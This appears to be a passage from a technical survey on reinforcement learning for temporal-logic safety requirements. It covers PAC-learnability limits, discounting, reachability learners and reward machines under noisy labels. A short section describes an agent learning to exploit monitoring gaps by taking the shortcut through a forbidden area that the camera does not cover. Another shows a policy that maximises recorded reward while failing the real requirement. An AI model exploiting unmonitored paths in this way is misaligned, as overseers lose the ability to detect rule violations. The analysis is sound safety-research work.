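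Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "No crash in the first two steps" is therefore PAC-learnable, but "never crash" and "eventually reach the goal" are not. Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety requirements and pointed out that it extends to long-run average rewards, because these can express safety.

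The proof by Yang and colleagues uses two environments that look alike. For example, suppose a faulty vehicle has to try one of two recovery procedures at every step. In the first environment, procedure 1 brings it to a permanent safe stop with probability $p$, procedure 2 makes it crash with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the procedures swap effects. In both, the vehicle is safe with probability 1 if it always uses the right procedure and crashes with probability 1 if it always uses the wrong one.

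Until the learner has seen a safe stop or a crash, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. Whatever policy it outputs can be nearly optimal in at most one of them, so in at least one environment it fails at least half the time. Choosing between the procedures at random would give a crash probability of 0.5 in both. To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both environments, the learner therefore needs

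$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,300 samples if $p$ is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no finite $N$ is enough for all environments. The result holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without having to travel there.

The same mistake hardly matters under a discounted reward. With $p$ at one in a million, a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1, always using the wrong procedure lowers the expected return by about 0.0001. The learner can therefore ignore very rare transitions and still be nearly optimal. Discounted rewards are both learnable and unfaithful because events in the distant future have almost no effect on them.

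Yang and colleagues also tested the algorithms of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their respective colleagues. In one test, the goal was to reach the safe stop in an environment of this kind, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each $p$, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the algorithms needed more samples when $p$ was smaller. A user who does not know $p$ therefore cannot tell whether an algorithm has had enough samples to learn such a policy.

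Some rewards with fixed parameters have a PAC guarantee. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves this for Bozkurt and colleagues' reward with two discount factors. A program can compute the value of a run to any desired accuracy from finitely many steps, because the remaining rewards add up to a negligible amount. But the guarantee is for the value of this reward, so it is informative about the probability of satisfying the requirement only if the discount factors suit the environment.

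The paper adds that the same proof strategy applies to the coin-tossing reward of Hahn and colleagues, but this can only be true if delays are also discounted. Without this discounting, the coin-tossing score for "eventually reach the goal" equals the satisfaction probability for every ζ, and Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can PAC-learn that objective.

### Setting a deadline

The simplest solution is to require safety only for a fixed number of steps. A vehicle that makes ten decisions per second takes 360,000 steps in a ten-hour shift, so its designer could require "no crash in the first 360,000 steps". This requirement is PAC-learnable by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, and it needs no discounting. However, the learner must know how much time is left, and a crash after step 360,000 does not violate the requirement.

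A deadline also helps when every action carries some risk, however small. If the vehicle drives forever, every policy eventually crashes with probability 1, so the probability of satisfying "never crash" is 0 for reckless and careful drivers alike. Over 360,000 steps, however, a policy with a one-in-a-million risk per step crashes with probability 0.30, and one with a one-in-a-billion risk crashes with probability 0.0004. A discounted reward would also prefer the careful driver here. Preferring a later crash is a fault only when some alternative offers a real chance of never crashing.

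### Discount factors that approach 1

PAC guarantees are about finite samples. A weaker guarantee is that a learner will eventually get it right if it keeps going. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm achieves even this for all LTL requirements, and Le and colleagues solved the problem in 2024.

Their algorithm optimises the long-run average reward from their reward machine indirectly, by solving a series of discounted problems. In round $k$, it uses any PAC algorithm to solve the problem with discount factor $1-1/k$, allowing an error of $1/k$ and a failure probability of $1/k^2$.

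If the two policies from the start of this section earn a reward of 1 for every step before a crash, B still has the higher discounted value in round 100, when the discount factor is 0.99. From round 101 onwards, A has the higher value, by more than the permitted error. If B crashed after 23,000 steps instead of 230, the switch to A would take about 10,000 rounds.

As with the Büchi reward, the proof relies on the number of positional policies being finite. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1, policies without the best long-run average fall short by a fixed gap, so a nearly optimal policy must be exactly optimal when the permitted error is small enough. The failure probabilities add up to less than 1.65, so on average fewer than two of the infinitely many rounds fail. Therefore, with probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is optimal.

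The learner cannot detect when it has reached that round, so an engineer who stops training after any given number of rounds has no guarantee about the resulting policy. The algorithm also has to run on the exponentially large reward machine.

### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do without rewards altogether. Their algorithm learns to reach a given set of target states with the highest possible probability. PAC learning is possible for this task if the learner knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities that are not zero. Since it usually does not, the algorithm guesses one and keeps lowering the guess. Stage $k$ works as follows:

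1. Assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least $2^{-k}$. Set the permitted error and the permitted failure probability to $2^{-k}$ as well.
2. Simulate many runs, using the best actions from the previous stage most of the time and random actions otherwise.
3. Estimate every transition probability and subtract a margin for sampling error.
4. Look for end components, and merge each one into a single state. Before doing so, sample its actions often enough that an exit with probability $2^{-k}$ would very likely have shown up. At stage 10, for a 1% chance of missing such an exit, this takes about 4,700 samples of an action.
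5. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target. The margins from step 3 leave some probability unassigned. The lower bound counts it as failure and the upper bound as success.
6. Output a positional policy that is best according to the upper bound.

If the rarest transition has probability one in a million, the guess is correct from stage 20 onwards. With enough simulated runs per stage, the policy from each later stage $k$ is within $2^{-k}$ of the best with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$. Once $2^{-k}$ is smaller than the gap between the best positional policy and the next best, any policy that close to the best is exactly optimal. As in the algorithm by Le and colleagues, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages output a wrong policy.

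Palasamudram and colleagues also give a lower bound for the gap when all probabilities are fractions. It is

$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\; 2^{-2|S|},$$

where $D$ is the largest common denominator that any action needs for its transition probabilities. For four states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the bound is about $6\cdot 10^{-24}$, which $2^{-k}$ reaches only at stage 78. Real gaps are usually much larger.

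Le and colleagues prove that the policies' values approach the optimum and that all policies from some round onwards are optimal. The newer paper describes its own guarantee as stronger because it incorrectly credits them with only the first result. It does improve on their work by relating that round to properties of the environment and by providing an implementation.

It also claims that any learner for reachability yields one for all LTL requirements. For "never crash", the target would be the set of states from which the vehicle can stay safe forever. The learner has to know this set, which depends on the possible transitions, but the proof assumes that the set is given. The paper cites the translation by Hahn and colleagues, which brings back the parameter ζ.

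The experiments covered nine standard benchmarks with 7 to 27,766 states, with ten trials each.

| Benchmark | States | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage at which it settled | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Philosophers 3 | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
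| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

In the three benchmarks not shown, the best probability was also 1 and the learner reached it by stage 2. Zeroconf is a weak test of learning because its best probability is 0, which makes every policy optimal.

These results do not test the algorithm in the theorem. Palasamudram and colleagues call the number of runs the theorem requires "astronomically large", and used a much smaller number that grows with the square of $k$ and with the number of states found so far. They also replaced the test for runs stuck in an end component with a quicker rule of thumb.

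The bounds converge late, which may be the more important result for an engineer. On the philosophers benchmark, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds only began to converge at around stage 16, so until then the algorithm could not show that its policy was good.

### Knowing a bound in advance

If the designer can supply a true lower bound on the transition probabilities, they do not have to guess. With a bound of 0.01, an action that can cause a crash has at least a 95% chance of causing one within 299 tries. With a bound of one in a million, reaching the same chance takes about 3 million tries. Yang and colleagues list other kinds of prior knowledge that make a PAC guarantee possible, such as the time the environment takes to reach a steady state.

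The guarantee depends on the bound being correct. If the designer states 0.01 but one transition has a probability of one in a million, the learner will usually stop long before that transition occurs, so its data will not show the error. An engineer may have a measured failure rate for a brake, but is unlikely to have measured probabilities for everything a pedestrian might do.

Yang and colleagues also describe an algorithm that always returns an error bound along with its policy. The bound can be as large as 1, which gives no information about the policy, but the user can see when this happens.

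### Requirements that allow any finite number of crashes

Kazemi and colleagues avoid discounting by optimising the long-run average reward, but only for communicating environments and absolute liveness requirements, which no finite beginning of a run can violate. The 2026 journal version also covers weakly communicating environments, where some states may not be reachable from others.

Many algorithms become slow or unstable as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In the standard method for computing discounted values, each round of updates multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so halving the error can take 69 rounds at 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.9999. Over long horizons, the values of good and bad actions can also become so similar that a neural network cannot distinguish them.

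Putting "eventually" in front of any requirement that some run can satisfy turns it into an absolute liveness requirement. But "never crash" then becomes "from some time on, never crash", which allows any finite number of crashes first. This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that somebody can pick up and restart, but not where a single crash kills someone. Such an environment would not be communicating anyway, because no policy leads back from the crash. The guarantee also covers only convergence in the limit.

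### Taking the safety rule out of the reward

All the approaches so far use one number to express everything the designer wants. Alternatively, the reward can cover only the task, with the safety rule as a separate constraint, like the delivery firm's limit on its crash probability. The designer then no longer has to decide how many delivered parcels would offset a crash.

But this fails if the constraint uses discounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, option A from the start of this section has a discounted cost of exactly 0.1 and option B has a discounted cost of 0.0991, so a limit of 0.1 allows both. If B delivers more parcels before it crashes, the learner chooses B. A limit of 0.0995 would allow only B. A limit of 0.1 on the actual crash probability allows A and rules out B, but the learner then has to estimate that probability, and the PAC result applies again.

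The designer can also give safety strict priority over the task. Kazemi and colleagues do this for absolute liveness requirements. Their approach resembles omega-regular reward machines, which do the same for Büchi conditions, but it uses a long-run average as the second objective. They also prove convergence for this combination.

Strict priority requires the learner to give up any number of parcels for any reduction in crash probability. If one policy crashes with probability 0.010000 and delivers 100 parcels, while another crashes with probability 0.009999 and delivers one, the learner has to choose the second. Detecting this difference would take roughly ten billion runs of each policy. In practice, the designer therefore has to set how large a difference in crash probability the learner may ignore, and this tolerance again trades safety for parcels.

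## Reward machines with noisy labels or learned memory

The faithful translations so far assume that somebody has written the correct memory and that the labels are correct at every step. In a real system, the learner trains with this memory while a sensor or classifier supplies the labels. Sometimes nobody has written the reward machine, so a program has to infer it.

### Q-learning on pairs of environment and machine state

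Reward machines date from 2018. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe how to train with one. Their starting point is Q-learning with one estimate for each action in each pair of environment state $s$ and machine state $u$. Suppose action $a$ leads to $s'$, while the machine moves to $u'$ and gives the reward $r$. The learner then moves its estimate $Q(s,u,a)$ part of the way towards

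$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',u',a').$$

This is ordinary Q-learning with a larger state. Because the program has access to the reward machine, it can also work out what the same step would have earned in every other machine state. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) uses these results to update the Q-value estimates for all machine states after every real step.

Take the car that should visit the petrol station exactly once, with a discount factor of 0.9. All estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The car has not been to the station yet and stays on the road twice:

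| Count before the step | Reward for staying | Estimate after the first step | Estimate after the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the real count) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| more than one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one visit, the car has a high estimate for staying on the road, although it has never done so. The original 2018 algorithm, QRM, keeps a separate table for each machine state and makes the same updates. With tables, CRM converges to an optimal policy if the learner keeps trying every action in every pair of environment and machine states. It needs one update per machine state at every step, which takes little computation for three counts but is impractical for the transition-recording machine of Le and colleagues.

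Toro Icarte and colleagues describe two other ways to speed up learning. Reward shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each machine state. In a discounted sum, all the $\Phi$ terms except the first cancel, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. The ranking of policies stays the same, so a faithful discounted reward remains faithful. The hierarchical method learns one sub-policy for each move between machine states and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It can settle on a suboptimal policy even when values are stored in tables. For example, a robot that should bring coffee to an office may go to the nearest coffee machine when another one would make the whole trip shorter, because the sub-policy earns a bonus for getting coffee quickly.

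### What label errors do to a faithful reward

All these methods need a labelling function, a program that determines which labels hold at each step. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) translates formulas from several languages into reward machines and assumes that the agent can always tell whether each label is true. The proofs in the earlier sections rely on the same assumption.

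Suppose instead that the sensor mislabels each step with probability 1%, independently of other steps. The probability of at least one error in 100 steps is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A visit counter cannot correct a false visit because the count cannot go down.

For the car, suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 after 200 steps if the recorded number of visits is one, and 0 otherwise. With correct labels, this reward is faithful to the requirement "stop exactly once in 200 steps". With the faulty sensor, it is not:

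| Behaviour | Probability of really stopping once | Probability that the record shows one stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop once, straight away | 1 | 0.14 |
| Never stop | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wait, and stop at the last step only if the record still shows none | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The last behaviour maximises the reward. If the sensor reports a false visit, the car earns the most reward by leaving the count at one and never stopping, so it meets the requirement only 14% of the time, although it could have met it with certainty.

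Under long-run averages, the three-state reward machine gives a useless reward. False visits keep occurring, so the count eventually exceeds one with probability 1, whatever the car does. Every policy then averages 0, so every policy maximises the reward. If the requirement is to visit a charger infinitely often, the same errors make every run look successful.

The theorems still hold, but they apply to the recorded labels. A policy that maximises the reward maximises the probability that these labels meet the requirement, but the labels can differ from what happened.

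Errors that depend on the robot's position can be worse, because the robot can learn to exploit them. Suppose two shortcuts cross a forbidden area and a camera covers only one. If the unmonitored shortcut is quicker or more likely to reach the goal, taking it earns more reward, and more training will not correct this.

### Keeping a probability for each machine state

One remedy is to track how likely each machine state is. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, do this in a method called Prob-IRM. Their example is a robot in an office of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor detects 99% of real coffee machines and correctly reports nothing in 99% of other cells. Because coffee machines are rare, a detection is right with probability only

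$$\frac{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}+0.01\cdot\frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

After one detection, the program therefore assigns a probability of about 0.65 to the machine state "has coffee" and 0.35 to "no coffee yet". The policy is a neural network that takes the robot's position and these probabilities as input. The reward is the machine's expected reward, which is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure.

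If the probabilities were exactly right given all sensor readings, the expected rewards would match, on average, those of a machine with the true labels. Maximising them would then give the best policy that relies only on the sensor readings. This follows from elementary probability and would restore a weaker form of faithfulness.

Prob-IRM's probabilities are not exact because the update treats every reading as new evidence. In an example from the paper, the robot stays in the coffee cell and gets the same reading twice more, which raises the probability of "has coffee" from 0.65 to 0.96 even though the robot has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues report that this has little practical effect in their experiments, but a sensor that always makes the same mistake in the same cell would still push the probability of an event that didn't happen close to 1.

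The method also learns the machine:

1. From each run's noisy readings, sample several label sequences that could have occurred.
2. Give sequences more weight if they come up more often.
3. Let a logic-programming system search for a machine that is simple and fits most of the weight.
4. Learn a new machine when the final probabilities disagree too much with the actual outcomes of the runs.

Step 4 depends on the strong assumption that the learner finds out with certainty, at the end of each run, whether it has succeeded, failed or not finished. Somebody must therefore be able to check the outcome reliably, even if the labels along the way are unreliable.

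### How well the beliefs work in tests

Parac and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in the office and three in a continuous environment, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls. The office tests used five sets of ten random maps, and the ball tests used five random seeds. They compared the method with three baselines. The first had the correct hand-written machine and the same kind of probabilities as the method. The second, ISA, learns machines but assumes that labels are correct. The third, Recurrent PPO, has no machine. Its memory is a recurrent network, which carries numbers from one step to the next.

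| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee | solves it at all noise levels | good without noise, much worse with it | never reliable |
| Bring coffee and mail | solves it at all noise levels | good without noise, much worse with it | fails |
| Visit four places in order | reliable except at the highest noise level | good without noise, fails with it | fails |
| Touch red, green, blue in order | solves it at all noise levels | good without noise, much worse with it | much slower |
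| Touch red before green, blue at any time | solves it at all noise levels | worse with noise | slower, but solves it |
| Touch four colours in order | solves it at all noise levels | fails even without noise | no progress |

Prob-IRM performed nearly as well as the hand-written machine on most tasks, but it took longer in the office because it first had to learn its own machine. ISA failed the last task because it timed out, which the researchers attribute to their distributed training setup.

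The sensors made fewer errors than the paper's highest stated error rate of 20% suggests. At that level, 20% of the sensor's reported detections are wrong. For something found in two of 108 cells, this requires a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time, or wrong about once in 200 steps. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required event were noisy.

Prob-IRM still performed worse on longer tasks. At the highest noise level, it did well on sequences of up to three places, started to degrade at four and dropped sharply at five. The method needs successful runs without any label errors to find the right machine, and the chance of such a run falls exponentially with the length of the task. For the four-place task at this noise level, searching for a machine took 27% of the total running time on average and up to 75%.

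When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the learned machine did better on the coffee task than the correct one. With the correct machine, false readings of "coffee" and "office" add a little to the estimated probability of success at every step, and the run ends once the estimated probability that the task is over exceeds 50%. With the learned machine, the estimated probability of success grew more slowly, so fewer runs ended too early. A machine that expresses the requirement exactly can therefore be harder to train with than an inexact one.

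In another test, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes supplied the labels. Their average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.95 for mail. The least reliable label, at 0.59, was for the decorations that the safety rule forbids the robot to break. With these labels, even the hand-written machine led to suboptimal policies.

### Machines generated from language and images

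Prob-IRM still needs somebody to choose the labels and provide sensors for them. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a large language model writes both the labels and the reward machine from a plain-language task description. A vision-language model then determines which labels hold in each image. During online training, a smaller classifier trained on the vision-language model's answers replaces it, because running the larger model at every step would take too much computation.

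The program again keeps a probability for each machine state, with two additions. The language model includes physical preconditions in the machine. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened, a single false "drawer open" label cannot complete the task. The language model also estimates which labels are likely in each machine state and which occur together. The researchers estimate each label's rates of false alarms and correct detections, which the update requires, from runs with known correct labels, so the method reduces manual labelling but still requires some.

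In tests on grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D environment, the method had higher success rates than existing methods that obtain rewards from vision-language models.

These results concern task completion and do not establish that a generated machine expresses a safety requirement. No theorem covers the translation from an English sentence to a machine. But the machine is finite, so an engineer can read it before training. If a formal version of the requirement exists, standard algorithms can also check whether the machine agrees with it on every sequence of labels. The labels need separate tests on images.

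### Conditions on raw measurements

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function. Each transition of a symbolic reward machine has a condition on the environment's state, such as "x is between 3 and 4 and y is above 2", so the machine can use the output of a standard environment directly. The paper's algorithm QSRM updates all machine states after each step, as QRM does, and converges under the same conditions as Q-learning. In experiments with discrete and continuous environments, the paper's methods did as well as existing reward-machine methods and better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

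Somebody still has to specify where the petrol station is, but now does so in the conditions. Measurement errors can also cause wrong transitions. If a condition is "x is at least 10", the robot is at x = 9.9, and the position error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the program wrongly takes the transition 31% of the time.

A second algorithm, LSRM, learns the machine as well. It starts with a one-state machine and compares the machine's rewards with those from the environment. Whenever they differ, it stores the run and looks for a new machine that agrees with all stored runs. Users can supply the possible conditions or only templates for them.

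LSRM needs an environment that already gives the right rewards, so it can make an existing reward function readable but cannot translate a requirement for which no reward exists. It also requires the learned machine to agree exactly with every stored run. Under noise, the machine would then reproduce measurement errors, which is why Prob-IRM is allowed to leave some of its examples unexplained.

### Machines inferred from behaviour

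Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer a reward machine without observing rewards or labels. Their method needs a model of the environment, an upper bound on the number of machine states, and the probability that an expert chooses each action after each history.

If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. For example, the car on the road is likely to drive to the station if it has not been there yet, and to stay if it has. Each such pair of histories gives one constraint, and a solver looks for labels and machine transitions that satisfy all the constraints.

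Shehab and colleagues prove that the method never needs histories longer than

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the bound on machine states. The proof runs the true machine and the inferred one side by side in the environment. A longer history must repeat some combination of environment state and two machine states. Cutting out the loop between the repetitions leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. A mistake that shows up in long histories would therefore also show up in short ones.

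For the car, with two environment states and at most three machine states, histories of up to 18 steps are enough. For a grid of 100 cells and four machine states, the bound is 1,600 steps, and there are enormously many possible histories of that length. The researchers therefore also propose an active version that obtains only selected extensions of the histories it already has. They demonstrate their results on several grid worlds.

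The method finds a machine that explains the expert's behaviour, but several machines may do so. If the expert follows a safety rule that never affects its choices in the observed environment, the constraints do not reflect that rule. The inferred machine may then omit the rule, even though it would matter in another environment.

### Recurrent networks as memory

A designer can also leave out the reward machine and let a recurrent network learn what to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compared five networks with memory and one without, training each with ten random seeds.

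In one environment, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so it has to remember which steps were right. The table gives the share of successful runs.

| Network | Reward of 1 for success | Also a small penalty for wrong steps | Also a reward for progress on the path | Success reward and exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
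| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

E3B, the exploration bonus in the last column, rewards the agent for observations that are new within the current run. It helped some networks much more than others, and the network without memory did worse with it.

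The penalty was only 1/128 per wrong step and did not change the best policy, yet every network stopped succeeding. Adding the exploration bonus brought most of the networks with memory back to about the values in the last column. Two rewards with the same best policy can lead to very different training results. Faithfulness cannot predict this kind of failure because it concerns the policies that maximise a reward.

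Success depended more on which behavior was rewarded than on how often. Rewarding progress on the path raised the success rates of all the networks with memory. When the agent got equally frequent rewards for returning to cells it had already visited, those networks succeeded in only 2% to 7% of runs. A reward machine that gives a reward for each completed stage of a task resembles the progress reward, so it may help a network learn what to store in memory, although this experiment did not test reward machines.

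Malegaonkar and colleagues use a perfect machine state as their standard of comparison. Together with the current observation and action, such a state predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would, so an agent that has it needs no further memory. A state that is sufficient to compute the reward can still be imperfect. On the invisible path, for example, a program can give a reward of 1 at the goal without a record of earlier attempts, but the agent needs that record to reach the goal. Even a faithful reward machine may therefore store too little for the policy of a robot that observes only part of its surroundings.

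No network was best on every task. In another task, the agent had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. GRU and LSTM, the weakest memory networks on the path task, learned to do this. RetNet and Mamba-2 failed, and GatedDeltaNet reached a success rate of only 0.3 to 0.4.

The recurrent baseline of Parac and colleagues failed on all three office tasks even with correct labels, but it was a small LSTM, and other recurrent networks might have done better. The methods with reward machines also used reward shaping by default. On the coffee task, Prob-IRM reached similar final results without shaping, so shaping does not explain the whole difference there.

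### What an engineer can check

A hand-written automaton is easy to inspect. An engineer can read the counts "none", "one" and "more than one", compare the transitions with the formula, and, if a model of the environment exists, run a model checker on its product with the automaton. The LSTM in the tests by Parac and colleagues stores its memory in 32 units, none of which has a defined meaning. The machines that Prob-IRM and LSRM learn are also readable, even though no person writes them.

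Whether a guarantee carries over depends on what the memory is used for. These papers do not study omega-regular faithfulness, so the following is an inference from the earlier theorems. If a written automaton computes the reward from correct labels and a recurrent network only helps the policy choose actions, the reward is as faithful as before. But the convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning does not cover the network, so training may still end with a poor policy. If a network also computes the reward, the theorems about acceptance conditions no longer apply, and the reward's faithfulness would need a separate proof.

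A written counter applies the same rules to every history, however long, so its count stays correct if the labels are correct. A recurrent network that has learned to count in runs of 500 steps is not guaranteed to count correctly in longer ones. Automata learned from data can also go wrong in new situations. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every successful run therefore includes coffee, so the simplest machine that fits the data only requires the robot to reach the office. If somebody later opens a second door, this machine will reward the robot for arriving without coffee.
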